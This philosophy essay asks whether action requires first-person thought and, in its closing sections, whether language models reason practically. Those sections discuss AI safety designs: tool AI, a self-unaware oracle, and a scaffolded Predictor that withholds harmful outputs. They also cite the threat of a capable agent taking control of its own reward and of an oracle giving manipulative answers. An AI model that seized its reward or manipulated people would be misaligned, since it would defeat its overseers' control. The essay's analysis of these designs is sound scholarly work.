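Bermúdez's second premise mentions "the person referred to" in a rationalization. Cappelen and Dever object that some rationalizations refer to no such person. When Herman closes the door because Nora is in danger, none of the attitudes they cite is about Herman, so he has no opportunity to mistake himself for someone else.

This defeats the argument as Bermúdez states it. A defender might try to repair it by giving Herman a different mistaken belief. If Herman believed that he was watching Nora on a screen in another building, this self-locating belief would stop him from reaching for the door, even though he had every attitude in the rationalization.

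The repaired argument would still need the first premise, which Cappelen and Dever also reject. Alex wants some water, believes there is some in the glass, and picks up the glass. Her desire and belief seem to explain what she does. But if someone tied her to her chair or drugged her, she could have the same attitudes and not pick up the glass. The explanation therefore fails the test in the first premise, as almost all explanations do.

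If Bermúdez requires only that the attitudes lead to action under normal conditions, he has to say that confusion about one's identity is normal. Cappelen and Dever answer with a parody. If Alex believed that lifting the glass would cause everyone on earth to be tortured, she wouldn't lift it. If that belief can count as normal, a complete explanation of her drinking has to mention torture. The same reasoning would make any belief essential to her action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the difficulty another way. If Bermúdez revises his first premise to exclude obstacles such as paralysis, his opponents will reply that his second premise also works by adding an obstacle, the belief that one is not the person in question.

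So the argument fails as it stands, but the comparison with torture is not entirely fair. Alex can drink without ever having thought about torture. Bermúdez asks why someone would collect a raffle prize if it had never occurred to him that he might have won. His question brings out a difference between two kinds of belief:

| Belief | What the agent does if she denies it | What she does if she has never thought about it |
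|---|---|---|
| Lifting this glass won't cause torture | She doesn't drink. | She drinks. |
| I have won the raffle | She doesn't collect the prize. | She doesn't collect the prize. |

The first belief matters only because the opposite belief would be an obstacle, whereas the second is a premise the winner needs. In the draft of their 2017 paper, Cappelen and Dever reply that people can act without considering whether the body parts they see around them are their own. Their reply is plausible for arms and legs, but it doesn't explain how someone could collect a prize without connecting the winner with herself.

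The thought an agent needs in order to act might still not contain an indexical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Morgan that draws on Millikan's idea of an active name for oneself. If François thinks of himself under such a name, then doubting that he is the person it refers to would mean doubting that he is himself, which hardly makes sense. Bermúdez's third premise would then be false of François. But a bystander who thinks of François under an ordinary name would not share all of François's attitudes, so the two would no longer be an example of people who share their impersonal attitudes but act differently.

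This makes the common argument depend on what it takes to share an attitude, which is also where Valente thinks indexical attitudes are special.

Morgan thinks a parallel argument about "now" does succeed. A name for oneself can be tied to the same body for life, but a name for noon would have to prompt the professor to leave his chair at noon and at no other time. It is hard to see how a name could do that without depending on when he thinks it.

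### One distance or two positions

In *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, Prosser (2015) argues for the essential indexical without comparing two agents' attitudes. He agrees with Cappelen and Dever that indexicality as such is not essential and that first-person thoughts need no special category of content. He limits his claim to a class of actions that people commonly perform, and leaves open whether any possible action falls outside it.

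To act on an object, people have to be sensitive to how they are related to it, for example to whether a cup is within reach. Lewis's two gods know every proposition of the form "S stands in relation R to o", including the ones about themselves, but they still cannot act. Prosser concludes that they have the right information but not in the form they need, which he calls first-person redundant.

He explains this with a creature, C, that lives on a line. It catches food by shooting out its tongue when the food is exactly one metre away. Anyone else who wanted to know when this happened would normally have to find the position of the food and the position of C, and then calculate the distance:

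*d* = |*x*<sub>food</sub> − *x*<sub>C</sub>|.

C needs only *d*. It could use echoes, which return after *t* = 2*d*/*v*, where *v* is the speed of sound. If *v* is 340 metres per second, C should strike when the echo takes about six thousandths of a second. C doesn't have to find out where C is, and seeing itself in a mirror would make no difference. People take the same short cut. Someone who lifts a suitcase can feel that it is heavy without comparing its weight with her own strength, but to judge whether it is heavy for her brother, she has to consider his strength.

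Prosser writes R(S, *o*) for an ordinary representation of the relation between S and an object *o*, and R({S}, *o*) for a first-person redundant one. Both represent the same relation. Anyone can have the ordinary representation, but only S can have the redundant one. He then gives a regress argument:

1. Suppose that S wants to act on *o* and has only the ordinary representation R<sub>1</sub>(S, *o*), such as "*o* is to S's left".
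2. Then S is in the same position as anyone else who wants to get S to act on *o*.
3. Anyone else would have to do this by acting on S, so S must also begin by acting on S.
4. To act on S, S needs to represent some relation R<sub>2</sub> between himself and S.
5. If this is another ordinary representation, R<sub>2</sub>(S, S), he is again in the same position as anyone else and needs a third.
6. This goes on until S has a first-person redundant representation.

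Acting on oneself in order to act on something else is unusual but perhaps possible. Prosser mentions Ian Waterman, who at 19 lost all sense of touch below the neck and his sense of where his limbs were. He was not paralysed, and learned with great difficulty to control his movements by watching his limbs.

The third step is the weak point. Other people have to push S or speak to him because their nerves don't run to his muscles, as his own do. His body could respond directly to the thought "*o* is to S's left", without his first doing anything to himself. Cappelen and Dever's action inventory works this way, and if such a mechanism is possible, the regress never begins.

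Prosser has a good answer, which Robbie illustrates. To fetch the book, Robbie's program orders a move 3 metres forward. The order contains a single distance and no label for Robbie. It concerns Robbie only because it goes to Robbie's wheels. If the order counts as a representation, it is first-person redundant, so Robbie's calculation ends with the kind of representation Prosser says it must. Prosser counts as a representation any mental state that one can usefully interpret as having content, even one the agent isn't aware of.

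Understood this way, the regress argument is convincing for agents that move around among things, but Cappelen and Dever could accept most of its conclusion. They deny that action requires first-person beliefs and desires, but they do not deny that something must connect an agent's movements with its surroundings, as in the fielder's case.

Prosser thinks human action involves more than this. People ask themselves whether they can reach something with the left hand or should use the right, and he takes this to show that they are often aware of such relations and use them in forming intentions. Even someone who moved objects by telekinesis would need this awareness to intend to move one object towards another and not the other way round. If a god could create a beer just by willing it, Prosser would exclude that act from his class, but he suspects that even the god would need some minimal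 awareness of being able to bring things about.

### When an explanation is complete

A good explanation of an action can leave out thoughts that the agent needed, just as explanations of fires leave out oxygen. Prosser illustrates this with a trip he made from St Andrews to London. He believed he had been invited to give a talk there and wanted to give it, which explains why he went, but he could not have made the journey without many more detailed beliefs and desires.

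The two sides are therefore using different standards for a complete explanation:

| A complete explanation must… | Are the impersonal attitudes enough when A curls up? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| cite attitudes that guarantee the action | No | Hardly any explanation passes, since paralysis is always possible. |
| cite attitudes that would lead anyone to act in the same way, other things being equal | It depends on whether being A is one of the "other things". | Each side can interpret the phrase to suit its own view. |
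| cite every mental state that played a part | No, if A had a first-person thought that played a part | A might have acted without that thought. |
| cite every attitude without which the agent would not have acted | It depends on how A came to act. | One has to know what A would have done otherwise. |

The last standard seems the most promising, because it gives sensible answers in cases that don't involve the first person. Alex's belief about the water belongs in the explanation of her drinking, because without it she would have left the glass alone. No belief about torture belongs there, because she would have drunk the water whether or not she had ever thought about torture.

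By this standard, whether A needs a first-person thought in order to act depends on her circumstances. If she sees the bear coming at her, she may curl up without any thought about who she is. If she hears on the radio that a bear is approaching A, she will do nothing until she connects the report with herself. Anyone who claims that every action requires a first-person thought would have to show that, even when A sees the bear, she would have stayed on her feet without one. Cappelen and Dever would have to show only that she, or some other possible agent, would have acted anyway.

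## Whether an intention must be about the one who has it

When A sees a bear coming and deliberately curls up, she presumably intends to curl up. If every intention is about the person who has it, as herself, then A had a first-person thought, even if no first-person *belief* led to it. If practical reasoning also ends in an intention, its conclusion would always be first-personal.

Matthew Babb argued in 2016 that action requires the first person for this reason. As Morgan (2018), in *Impersonal Intentions*, sets it out, the argument has three steps:

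1. Intentional action requires intentions.
2. Every intention is indexical, because it is about its owner as himself.
3. So intentional action is essentially indexical.

Babb regards step 1 as close to a truism. Morgan accepts it, though he mentions a looser sense of "intentional" in which a spider acts intentionally because the whole animal directs its movements. The dispute is about step 2.

### Intending to leave and intending that someone leave

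"Jill intends to leave" contains no word for the person who is to leave, but that person can only be Jill. Linguists explain this by positing an unpronounced subject, PRO, which here refers to her. In "Jill intends that Jack leave", the person who is to leave is Jack, so the sentence seems to report an intention that is not about Jill.

Babb thinks that even Jill's intention that Jack leave is about Jill. She can carry out an intention to leave by simply going, but to get Jack to leave she has to do something such as call him a taxi, and he still has to decide to get in. Babb therefore reads "Jill intends that Jack leave" as short for "Jill intends to see to it that Jack leaves". Without the added words, he says, the sentence would imply that Jill has direct authority over Jack's agency. She would make his decisions rather than merely influence them, and to do that she would have to be Jack.

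Babb's other evidence is that people can resolve conflicts among their intentions. On Monday Jill forms the intention to phone her mother at four on Thursday. On Wednesday, not thinking of this, she agrees to meet her boss at that hour. When she notices the clash, she gives up one of the plans. Babb says a mere computer would crash, whereas Jill "(qua herself)" recognises the conflict and makes an executive decision.

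Morgan agrees that nobody can make another person's decisions, but he doubts that this supports step 2. "Jill intends that the tea be in the cup" involves no second agent. Taking the sentence at face value, as reporting an intention about some tea and a cup, does not give Jill authority over anybody. Babb may still want to add "see to it", but he needs another reason.

Another example suggests that the added words can change the meaning. Morgan, in *Temporal indexicals are essential* (2019), imagines intending that the birds in his garden have enough food, while hoping there are enough worms that he won't have to do anything. If there are, things have turned out as he intended, but it would be odd to say that he *saw to it*. A defender of Babb could reply that Morgan only hoped the birds would have enough, and intended to put out seed if they didn't.

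### The goal and the person pursuing it

Babb's view resembles an older one, that people can intend only their own actions. Ferrero (2013), in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, calls this the own action condition, and its defenders include Castañeda, Annette Baier and John Searle. The two views differ slightly, because someone who intends that he be at a party tonight, and wouldn't mind if a friend carried him there asleep, has an intention about himself but not about his own action. But Babb's "see to it" turns every intention into one about the owner's action, so Ferrero's objections also apply to Babb.

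Ferrero thinks that an intention directs a person's abilities towards a goal, and that this goal distinguishes it from other intentions. A goal can be far removed from anything the person does, and may include what other people do. The person's own agency is always involved, because she has to start from where she is, with the powers she has, but that doesn't make her agency part of the goal.

He distinguishes three forms that an intention can take, where *g* is the goal and φ-ing is something the person does. Applied to Perry, who has now discovered the torn sack in his cart, they look like this:

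| Form of the intention | What Perry intends | If he gets an assistant to right the sack |
|---|---|---|
| that *g* | that the sack be upright | He has carried out his intention. |
| that (by way of my φ-ing) *g* | that the sack be upright, which he plans to achieve by righting it himself | He has carried it out, but not as he planned. |
| that *g*-by-way-of-my-φ-ing | that the sack be upright through his own efforts, perhaps to make amends | He has not carried it out. |

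Perry himself appears in the content of the intention only in the last two rows. Ferrero thinks everyday intentions very commonly take these forms, which is why people usually say "I intend to" rather than "I intend that".

Ferrero's account also helps with the birds. On his view, a person doesn't carry out an intention just because the goal comes about. Morgan achieves nothing if he forgets the birds and they find worms, but he achieves his goal if he keeps an eye on them, ready to put out seed, even if he never has to. A defender of Babb can say that keeping watch in this way *is* seeing to it. Ferrero's reply to this sort of move is that "seeing to it", in so broad a sense, covers whatever a person does in successfully pursuing any goal. Everyone who intends something aims at that, so it does not distinguish one intention from another, and he therefore denies that it is part of their content.

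This reply assumes that whatever all intentions share cannot be part of their content. Lewis would reject the corresponding assumption about beliefs, since he holds that all beliefs are de se. Ferrero's argument therefore removes a reason to think that intentions must be about their owners, but does not rule out a theory on which they all are.

### Two models of impersonal intention

Morgan describes two ways an intention might fail to be first-personal. In his example, Jill destroys Ayers Rock by pressing a button that launches a missile.

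On the worldly model, Jill's only intention is that Ayers Rock cease to exist. Processes she is unaware of select pressing the button, much as such processes select which muscles to twitch when someone raises an arm. Morgan doubts that a real person would act this way, because a real person could say "I am pressing this button". But he thinks anyone who calls the model impossible has to explain what is incoherent about it.

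On the self-name model, Jill's intention is about Jill, but it refers to her with @Jill, one of Millikan's active names, rather than with an indexical.

Morgan argues that both models can account for Babb's evidence:

| Babb's evidence | Worldly model | Self-name model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can make another person's decisions. | An intention about a rock involves nobody else's decisions. | @Jill refers to Jill, so her intentions settle only what she does. |
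| People resolve conflicts among their own intentions. | An automatic process could remove one of the two intentions. | Jill can notice that two of @Jill's intentions conflict, and give one up. |

Even if Jill had to think "I intend both of these things" to resolve the conflict, the two intentions need not be about her. Someone who notices "I believe that climate change is real, and I believe that it isn't" has a first-person thought about two beliefs, but neither belief is about him.

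Morgan also doubts that Babb's premise would explain the supermarket case even if it were true. The unaware shopper intends that the messy shopper stop making a mess. On Babb's reading, he intends that *he himself* see to it that this person stops. His intention was then first-personal all along, and a lack of first-person content cannot be why he left his own sack alone. Babb could answer that before the discovery the shopper intends to catch someone, that afterwards he intends to right a sack, and that each intention leads to the act it describes. That seems correct, but then the discovery changes which act he intends, and his new belief that he is the messy shopper explains the change.

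### Actions that come from intending to act

In *Intention, Action, and De Se Indexicality*, Francescotti (2024) rejects both Babb's argument and Bermúdez's argument comparing agents with the same impersonal attitudes. He doubts that all intentions have a first-person ingredient. But he argues that one class of intentional actions, apparently a very large one, must originate in first-person thought.

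Francescotti calls an action an intention-to action if the agent's own intending *to* do something causes it. He holds that nobody can intend to leave without intending that she herself leave. So if Jill leaves the party because she intended to leave, a first-person state is among the causes of her leaving.

Francescotti adds that intending that one do something may not be enough for intending *to* do it. He cites an example that James Higginbotham attributes to Michael Martin. A man who intends to stop smoking intends to do the stopping himself, while a man who merely intends that he stop smoking might pay someone to take his cigarettes away by force. Both men have first-person intentions, so first-person content doesn't explain the difference. Castañeda could say that only the first man endorses the practition "I to stop smoking".

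Restricting the claim to intention-to actions protects it from most of the critics' examples. Francescotti notes that someone could agree with Cappelen and Dever that companies act without first-person states and still insist that companies never perform intention-to actions. But the restriction also makes the claim less informative about what agents need. If Jill could destroy Ayers Rock by forming only a worldly intention, her action would not be an intention-to action, even though it would destroy the rock.

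The claim also depends on the step from "Jill intends to leave" to "Jill intends that she herself leave". Small, who thinks that people intend "doables" such as leaving, could deny that the content of Jill's intention includes a reference to anyone. Lewis would not need the step, since the two sentences report the same intention on the natural extension of his theory.

### An intention satisfied by luck

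In *Accidentally about me*, Morgan (2018) makes the more ambitious argument that every intentional action involves a first-person intention, because otherwise the agent would succeed only by luck.

The argument starts from knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a true belief but doesn't know the time. Luck can also affect *whom* a belief is about, as in a case Morgan takes from Richard Kimberly Heck. A man with amnesia checks into a hospital, and his doctor, Tony, decides to call him "George Orwell". Alex, talking about the writer, tells her that George Orwell wrote *1984*, and Tony comes to believe this of her patient. The patient happens to be the writer, so her belief is true, but it isn't knowledge, because only coincidence connects the man she is thinking of with the man Alex meant.

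Morgan applies the same idea to action. Ruth has forgotten who she is and deliberately takes a step backward. If her intention is written as "*t* takes a step backward", the question is what makes *t* refer to Ruth. Suppose, absurdly, that *t* refers to whoever is Josh Dever's favourite author, and that this is Ruth. She forms the intention, her body moves, and she has done what the intention required. If Dever had preferred the historian Eric Hobsbawm, as he easily might have, Ruth's body would still have moved, but the intention would have required Hobsbawm to step back.

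Even a description that Ruth could not have failed to fit, such as "the person who grew from a certain egg and sperm", would not help, because nothing about it connects it with the body that her intentions move. Her intentions move her body because they are hers. Morgan concludes that *t* must refer to Ruth *because she is the one who has the intention*, which is how first-person thoughts refer on the standard view.

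So far the argument covers only intentions that are about their owner. To deal with worldly intentions, which are not, Morgan takes up an example of Magidor's. In Morgan's version, Ofra intends that Oxfam receive a donation, and she gives it some money. Magidor suggests that she need not also think about giving it herself, just as someone raising a hand need not think about her shoulder blade. Morgan replies that Ofra may have no idea what her shoulder blade did, but she can surely say that she gave the money herself and didn't persuade a friend to. Once she is set on giving it, she also stops looking for other ways to get Oxfam a donation. He infers that she has a real intention to donate. He adds that even an unconscious command to donate would be about Ofra because it was hers.

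Morgan also uses the argument against Millikan. If everyone's active self-name refers to its owner because he is the one thinking with it, then all these names are instances of a single sign that refers to different people, and such a sign is an indexical. But @RM might instead refer to Ruth Millikan because it acquired its function in controlling her body. Then the body it refers to and the body it moves would not be the same by luck. Other people's active names would get their reference in the same way as hers, but people also get their ordinary names in the same way as one another, and that doesn't make "Ruth" and "Josh" one sign. So Morgan's argument requires a dependable connection between the person an intention is about and the body it moves. An indexical would provide that connection, but a name might too.

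Morgan does not maintain the conclusion in his later papers. In the 2019 paper he calls it an open question whether action needs first-person thought, and in *Islands of Perspectival Thought* (2023) he answers that it does not. The 2023 paper does not mention the argument about luck, so readers have to work out where he now thinks it fails.

In the 2023 paper, Morgan discusses Ofra again and accepts that she could act on the worldly intention alone. He grants that adult human beings will almost always also have the intention "I bring it about that Oxfam receives a donation". But a state can be present without explaining anything, like the belief "I am I", which everyone has whatever they do. He also sees no obvious reason why there couldn't be an agent whose thoughts were all about the things it acts on. This later verdict seems better, because Ofra's ability to say how she gave the money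 is evidence about people like her, but the claim in dispute covers every possible agent.

### "Why her?" and "Why then?"

Morgan now thinks that an agent can act without thinking of herself as herself, but he argues that she can't act without thinking of the present as present. Suppose a bell-ringer has intended since breakfast to ring the church bell at noon. When noon comes, she stands still because, like Perry's professor, she hasn't realised it is noon. Then she looks at her watch and pulls the rope.

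Morgan asks two questions about an action like this. Why did *she* ring the bell, when other people didn't? Why did she ring it *then*, and not earlier or later? He thinks both questions must have at least a superficial answer that cites her mental states.

When a person acts, the reason it was she who acted and not someone else can be that the intention was hers. Intentions do not pass from one person to another, so hers could only result in her own action, whatever the intention was about. Morgan tests this with a case in which a man takes control of another person's unconscious body and uses it to shoot the President. The man's intention has not become the other person's, and the other person has done nothing.

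No similar answer works for "Why then?". The bell-ringer had the intention at noon, but she also had it at nine and at ten. In outline, the argument runs:

1. If someone acts intentionally, something about her mental states explains why she acted at that time and not at another.
2. The fact that she had the intention at that time doesn't explain it, because people often have intentions for hours before they act on them.
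3. So the content of the intention has to explain it.
4. An intention to ring the bell at some time or other doesn't favour noon over any other time.
5. An intention to ring it at noon explains why she rings at noon only if she takes it to be noon *now*.
6. So she needs a de nunc thought, a thought about the present time as present.

The contrast rests on a difference between people and times. A person exists at many times and has to act at one of them, but she is only one person, so she doesn't have to act through one of several.

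Morgan argues that an agent does not choose who will act, even when she could ask someone else to do the task. If the bell-ringer asks the verger to ring the bell, she acts by asking, and he then acts on an intention of his own. Her choice between pulling the rope and speaking to the verger is a choice of means, which Morgan thinks unconscious processes could make.

This contrast weakens an argument Morgan had used against Babb. In *Impersonal Intentions*, he objected that Babb's premise could not explain why someone who doesn't know the time misses a meeting, and he expected that case and the supermarket case to have a common explanation. If thoughts about oneself and thoughts about the present play different roles in action, there is less reason to expect a common explanation.

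### Whether a timer could replace "now"

In the 2019 paper, Morgan gives two reasons to doubt that the bell-ringer could do without a thought about the present if she had a built-in timer that set her arms moving at noon. First, unconscious mechanisms can learn to close a door because the movements are much the same each time, but 3 p.m. on a particular date comes only once. Second, he thinks the mechanism would have to send the body some instruction that involved "now".

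Neither reason seems decisive. Although noon on a given date comes only once, noon comes every day, and a mechanism could also learn to count off three hours. An instruction to pull the rope needs no "now" if the muscles contract as soon as it arrives, just as the instruction to Robbie's wheels needed no label for Robbie.

A better objection concerns what the timer would bring about. If it makes her arms jerk at noon and this takes her by surprise, she hasn't rung the bell intentionally. If instead it gives her an urge to pull and she goes along with it, she seems to have settled on pulling *now*, and so to have the thought the timer was meant to replace.

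But a pianist who has eight bars' rest comes in at the right moment, intentionally and without surprise, though she may not have the thought that now is the time. Morgan would say that her earlier intention has become one about the present. On Ferrero's account, someone who begins to do what she planned doesn't need a new intention to take over from the old one. She enters another stage of the same pursuit, and it is not obvious that only a thought about the present could start that stage.

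Step 2 of the argument is also questionable because it relies on a fact about people, that they can form an intention and act on it later. Morgan grants that if everyone acted on an intention at the moment of forming it, the time of the intention would explain the time of the action. Such an agent seems possible, and by his own reasoning it could act without any thought about the present. Yet he claims that *every* intentional action involves such a thought, and he rejected the corresponding claim about the first person because of a merely possible agent. He could reply that such short-lived states would not be intentions, since many philosophers think that intentions exist to coordinate what people do over time. In that case, agents need "now" because they can put off what they have decided to do.

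## Language models that state the best action

A language model continues the text it receives, and some of its continuations say what to do. Suppose a model receives the logs of a web server that has stopped responding, and produces the sentence "restart the server". The advice is correct, and it mentions neither the model nor anyone else. What happens next depends on the surrounding software:

- In the answer case, a chat window shows the sentence to an administrator, who may or may not act on it.
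- In the command case, a program turns the sentence into a command and runs it, and the server restarts.
- In the instruction case, a program forwards the sentence to another AI agent, which has access to the server and restarts it.

The prompt is the same in all three cases, so the model computes the same thing, except for random variation in its choice of words. A theory on which reasoning depends only on what happens inside the reasoner must therefore treat the cases alike. A theory can distinguish them only by considering the software around the model or what happens afterwards. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) recommends distinguishing the model from the system that contains it. In the command case, the model only produces text, and the larger system restarts a server.

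In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers sets aside the question of whether a model believes or intends anything. Congdon (2025) quotes the paper at length in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the corresponding belief, and he defines quasi-desires in the same way. He admits that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has such states. But these definitions make it possible to ask what role the first person plays without first deciding whether models have minds.

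### What each position implies

The verdicts below are inferences from each theory's premises, not claims that the philosophers themselves have made about this example.

| Position | Premise that decides the case | Is there practical reasoning about the server? |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | What someone decides depends only on what is in his head. | The answer is the same in all three cases. It is yes if the model self-ascribes restarting the server. |
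| Castañeda | "X to do A" is practical content, whoever X is. | Yes in all three cases, but it ends in a prescription and not an intention. |
| Broome | Enkratic reasoning starts from an ought that the reasoner takes as its own. | Only if the model believes that it itself ought that the server restarts. |
| Gjelsvik | The conclusion is the reasoner's own action, and its content includes "I". | At most in the command case. |
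| Small | The reasoner must know that it can do one thing by doing another. | Only if the model knows that it can get the server restarted. |
| Cappelen and Dever | An impersonal intention leads to action if it matches something the agent can do. | Yes in the command case, without any "I". |

Castañeda's verdict depends on reading the sentence literally. An imperative has an unspoken subject, "you", so the model seems to have concluded "you to restart the server". In the command case, the software carries out a prescription addressed to nobody in particular. To show that the model had formed an intention, one would have to show that it thought of itself as the one who was to restart the server.

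Broome's requirement is easier to meet in one respect. His example of Letizia and the donkey owners implies that the model need not think of the restart as something it will do, provided it takes the *ought* as its own. But Enkrasia applies only if the model also believes that the restart depends on its intention. A model could reasonably believe this if it knew that an obedient agent was waiting for instructions, but not if it knew that an administrator might ignore it. The prompt here doesn't specify which is true.

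On Gjelsvik's view, reasoning that ends with advice to an administrator is theoretical reasoning about a practical matter. The instruction case resembles Anscombe's messenger, who acts on premises that someone else gives him. If Anscombe was right about the messenger, the agent that restarts the server draws the practical conclusion from the model's premises. In the command case, the system has to make "*I* am restarting the server" true, and nothing in the output suggests that first-person content.

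Cappelen and Dever can say that in the command case restarting the server is in the system's action inventory, so the intention leads to action. The instruction case depends on whether the second agent counts as part of the system, and the same question arises for the executive and his assistants. Perry's later work supports a similar verdict on the command case. On many computers the command "reboot", given without an argument, restarts whichever machine runs it, so neither the command nor the program that issues it has to identify the machine. The machine can go unmentioned, as the place does in the Z-landers' talk of rain, until someone connects another machine and sends the command there by mistake.

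Morgan's argument about time makes no difference if the software runs each command immediately. If the model writes "restart the server at 3 a.m.", the system has to store the command and run it at that time, which an ordinary scheduling program can do by checking a clock. Morgan would probably say that the scheduler has no intentions, and that the system restarts the server intentionally at 3 a.m. only if the system takes it to be 3 a.m. *now*.

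All these verdicts concern reasoning about the server. Writing an answer is also an action, so a model might reason practically about what to write and only theoretically about what to do with the server. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, would deny even this, at least for a language model on its own. They argue that such a model isn't an autonomous agent, because its activity doesn't produce or maintain it, it doesn't generate its own goals, and it isn't fully the source of its interaction with its surroundings. Self-reference isn't one of these conditions, so a model could describe itself perfectly and still fail all three.

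### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool instead of becoming an agent. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both systems use a data set to calculate which action would maximise some parameter. The tool then summarises the calculation for a user, including what the action would cause and which other actions would score well, whereas the agent carries out the action. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of a tool, Google Maps, which plans routes much better than he can but doesn't drive the car.

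Under this proposal, a language model states the best action but does not carry it out. If someone asks such a tool to prevent human suffering, it might list killing everyone as one plan and curing all diseases as another. The safety comes from the person, who can reject the first plan. A lack of self-reference does not explain it, because a tool can print "I recommend the second plan", and a robot that follows an early planning program can act without any term for itself.

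The three server cases show how little separates a tool from an agent. The answer case is a tool in Karnofsky's sense and the command case is an agent, although the model and its output are the same. Someone tired of approving every restart can connect the output to the operating system in an afternoon. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?*, a retrospective on the debate, lists similar replies, including that tools supporting humans would be less efficient and less economically valuable than more autonomous systems. These replies concern whether people would keep using tools, so Karnofsky could accept them and still maintain that a tool is safer.

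### An oracle that does not know it exists

In 2019, Steven Byrnes proposed removing self-knowledge instead. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a system that builds a model of the world from data such as the internet, but gives no special status in that model to itself, its parts or its effects. People use the system by asking for a prediction, such as the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years. If the scenario mentions combining two therapies, doctors can try the combination.

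Byrnes imagines the oracle running on a supercomputer in Mexico. It may learn from the news that a research project is using that computer, but it won't conclude that it is the project. He holds that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person perspective, and compares this with Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is". Lewis illustrates the same idea with two gods who know every proposition about their world but not which god they are.

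Byrnes explains in the discussion of his post that a system needs two kinds of knowledge to steer the world through its answers. It has to know what it is doing, for example that it is writing a 1 in a certain register, and what that causes, such as a programmer reading the 1 and changing her behaviour. He proposes to withhold the first kind, self-knowledge, because the second is hard to filter out of data about the world.

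But this protects people only from steering that depends on self-knowledge. If someone connected the oracle's output to a server, a prediction such as "the administrators restart the server" could cause a restart even though the oracle didn't know it had any output. A commenter on the post makes a related point about biological evolution, which has no concept of itself but still behaves somewhat as if it were trying to preserve and spread itself.

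The oracle can also have beliefs that are in fact about itself. If it reads that an oracle in Mexico has cured cancer, and people then ask it about Alzheimer's disease, it may answer by predicting what that oracle will say. If it wrongly believed that the oracle in Mexico was manipulative, it might produce a manipulative answer as an honest prediction. Byrnes thinks this is very unlikely but suggests asking for a cure that a group discovers without access to any AI oracle.

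The more basic objection is that nobody knows how to build such a system. Another commenter grants that it would probably be safe, but argues that knowing that one affects the world helps one predict it, so a system that learns to predict well may come to represent itself. The commenter also doubts that anyone could tell in advance whether this would happen. Byrnes replied that he was brainstorming, and corrected some of his examples. He had claimed that an idealised learning program would not contain the statement "I am a hypercomputer", but that program works by choosing another program, and it is not obvious whether the chosen program would be self-unaware.

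### A predictor without a stake

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a third approach, Scientist AI, which focuses on goals, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue against training AI by reward partly because a capable agent may learn to take control of the reward itself. They compare such an agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once it grows up and realises how strong it is, it can just take the fish.

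Self-knowledge matters in this argument if the agent wants *its own* reward, because it then has to find out which computer stores that reward, just as Perry has to find out whose sack is leaking. But an agent might instead want the number at a certain memory address to be high. An agent with access to that address could pursue this impersonal goal without knowing that the number had ever been its reward, so taking away self-knowledge would stop only the first agent.

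Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the latest version of the design. It works in three stages:

1. Software converts the training data into statements, and separates "someone claimed *x*" from "*x* is true". Most texts become records that a certain source made a certain claim on a certain date.
2. A Predictor learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given other statements. Training rewards it for explaining the data, and never for what happens after anyone uses its predictions.
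3. Ordinary program code, the scaffold, decides what to do with the predictions. It can withhold any output that seems too dangerous.

The first stage turns "I want to survive" in an online post into a record that a particular user wrote those words on a particular day. The "I" then refers to that user, and the Predictor treats the sentence as something to explain instead of a wish to adopt. Bengio and colleagues introduce this stage to keep human goals out of the Predictor, not to prevent it from thinking about itself.

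In fact they expect the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own outputs. To decide whether to withhold an output, the scaffold compares the predicted log-odds of harm with and without it, where a probability *p* has log-odds

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Suppose the Predictor gives a 2% chance of serious data loss if the system sends "restart the server", and a 0.1% chance if it sends nothing. The log-odds are about −3.9 and −6.9, a difference of about 3. If the designers set the limit on this difference at 2, the scaffold withholds the command. The Predictor can answer both questions in the third person, about "the system", because the scaffold controls what the system sends.

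Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor *disinterested*, meaning that it has no stake in the outcomes of its predictions. They argue that serious harm would require errors that fit together across many answers, that very few possible Predictors make such errors, and that nothing in training favours those few. They use this to bound the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound depends on assumptions about training, which they hope to test, but it doesn't assume that the Predictor lacks a concept of itself, so if the argument works, it covers a Predictor that knows which predictions are its own.

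LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from Bengio's research organisation, says that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse or larger agents that people build on the Predictor. But LawZero is now working on such agents. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that the same mathematics could be used to build an agent with similar guarantees. Wiblin's introduction to the interview reports that critics doubt the approach would be so sound in practice. Such an agent would bring back the execution that Karnofsky wanted to remove, and LawZero would have to show that the Predictor's lack of goals carries over to a system trained to act.

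### What a model's "I" might refer to

If a model wrote "*I* ought to restart the server", it would not be obvious who had the obligation. Chalmers considers four answers to the question of what people talk to when they talk to a language model, as Congdon reports:

| Candidate | Chalmers's verdict |
|---|---|
| The model, a large set of numbers | The numbers do nothing until hardware runs them. |
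| A hardware instance, the machinery running the model | The provider may move a conversation between machines, and one machine may handle many conversations. |
| A virtual instance, one running copy of the model spread over several machines | The provider may switch models during a conversation without the user's partner seeming to disappear. |
| A thread, a series of instances linked by the conversation's history | This is the best candidate. |

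Each instance in a thread receives the record of the conversation so far and continues from there. Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture* announcement, for a talk by Chalmers with the same title as his paper, describes the result as a virtual entity bound to a conversation-based memory thread.

What "I" refers to affects practical conclusions. Suppose a model writes "I'll restart the server when the backup finishes", and other hardware handles the next step. If "I" referred to the original hardware, the plan would belong to something that may have no further part in the conversation. If it refers to the thread, the later instance can find the plan in the record and carry it out as its own. The referent also matters if the second agent in the instruction case runs on the same model. If "I" referred to the model, the model would be instructing itself. If it refers to the thread, there are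 two agents, and each needs a way to tell which instructions are for it.

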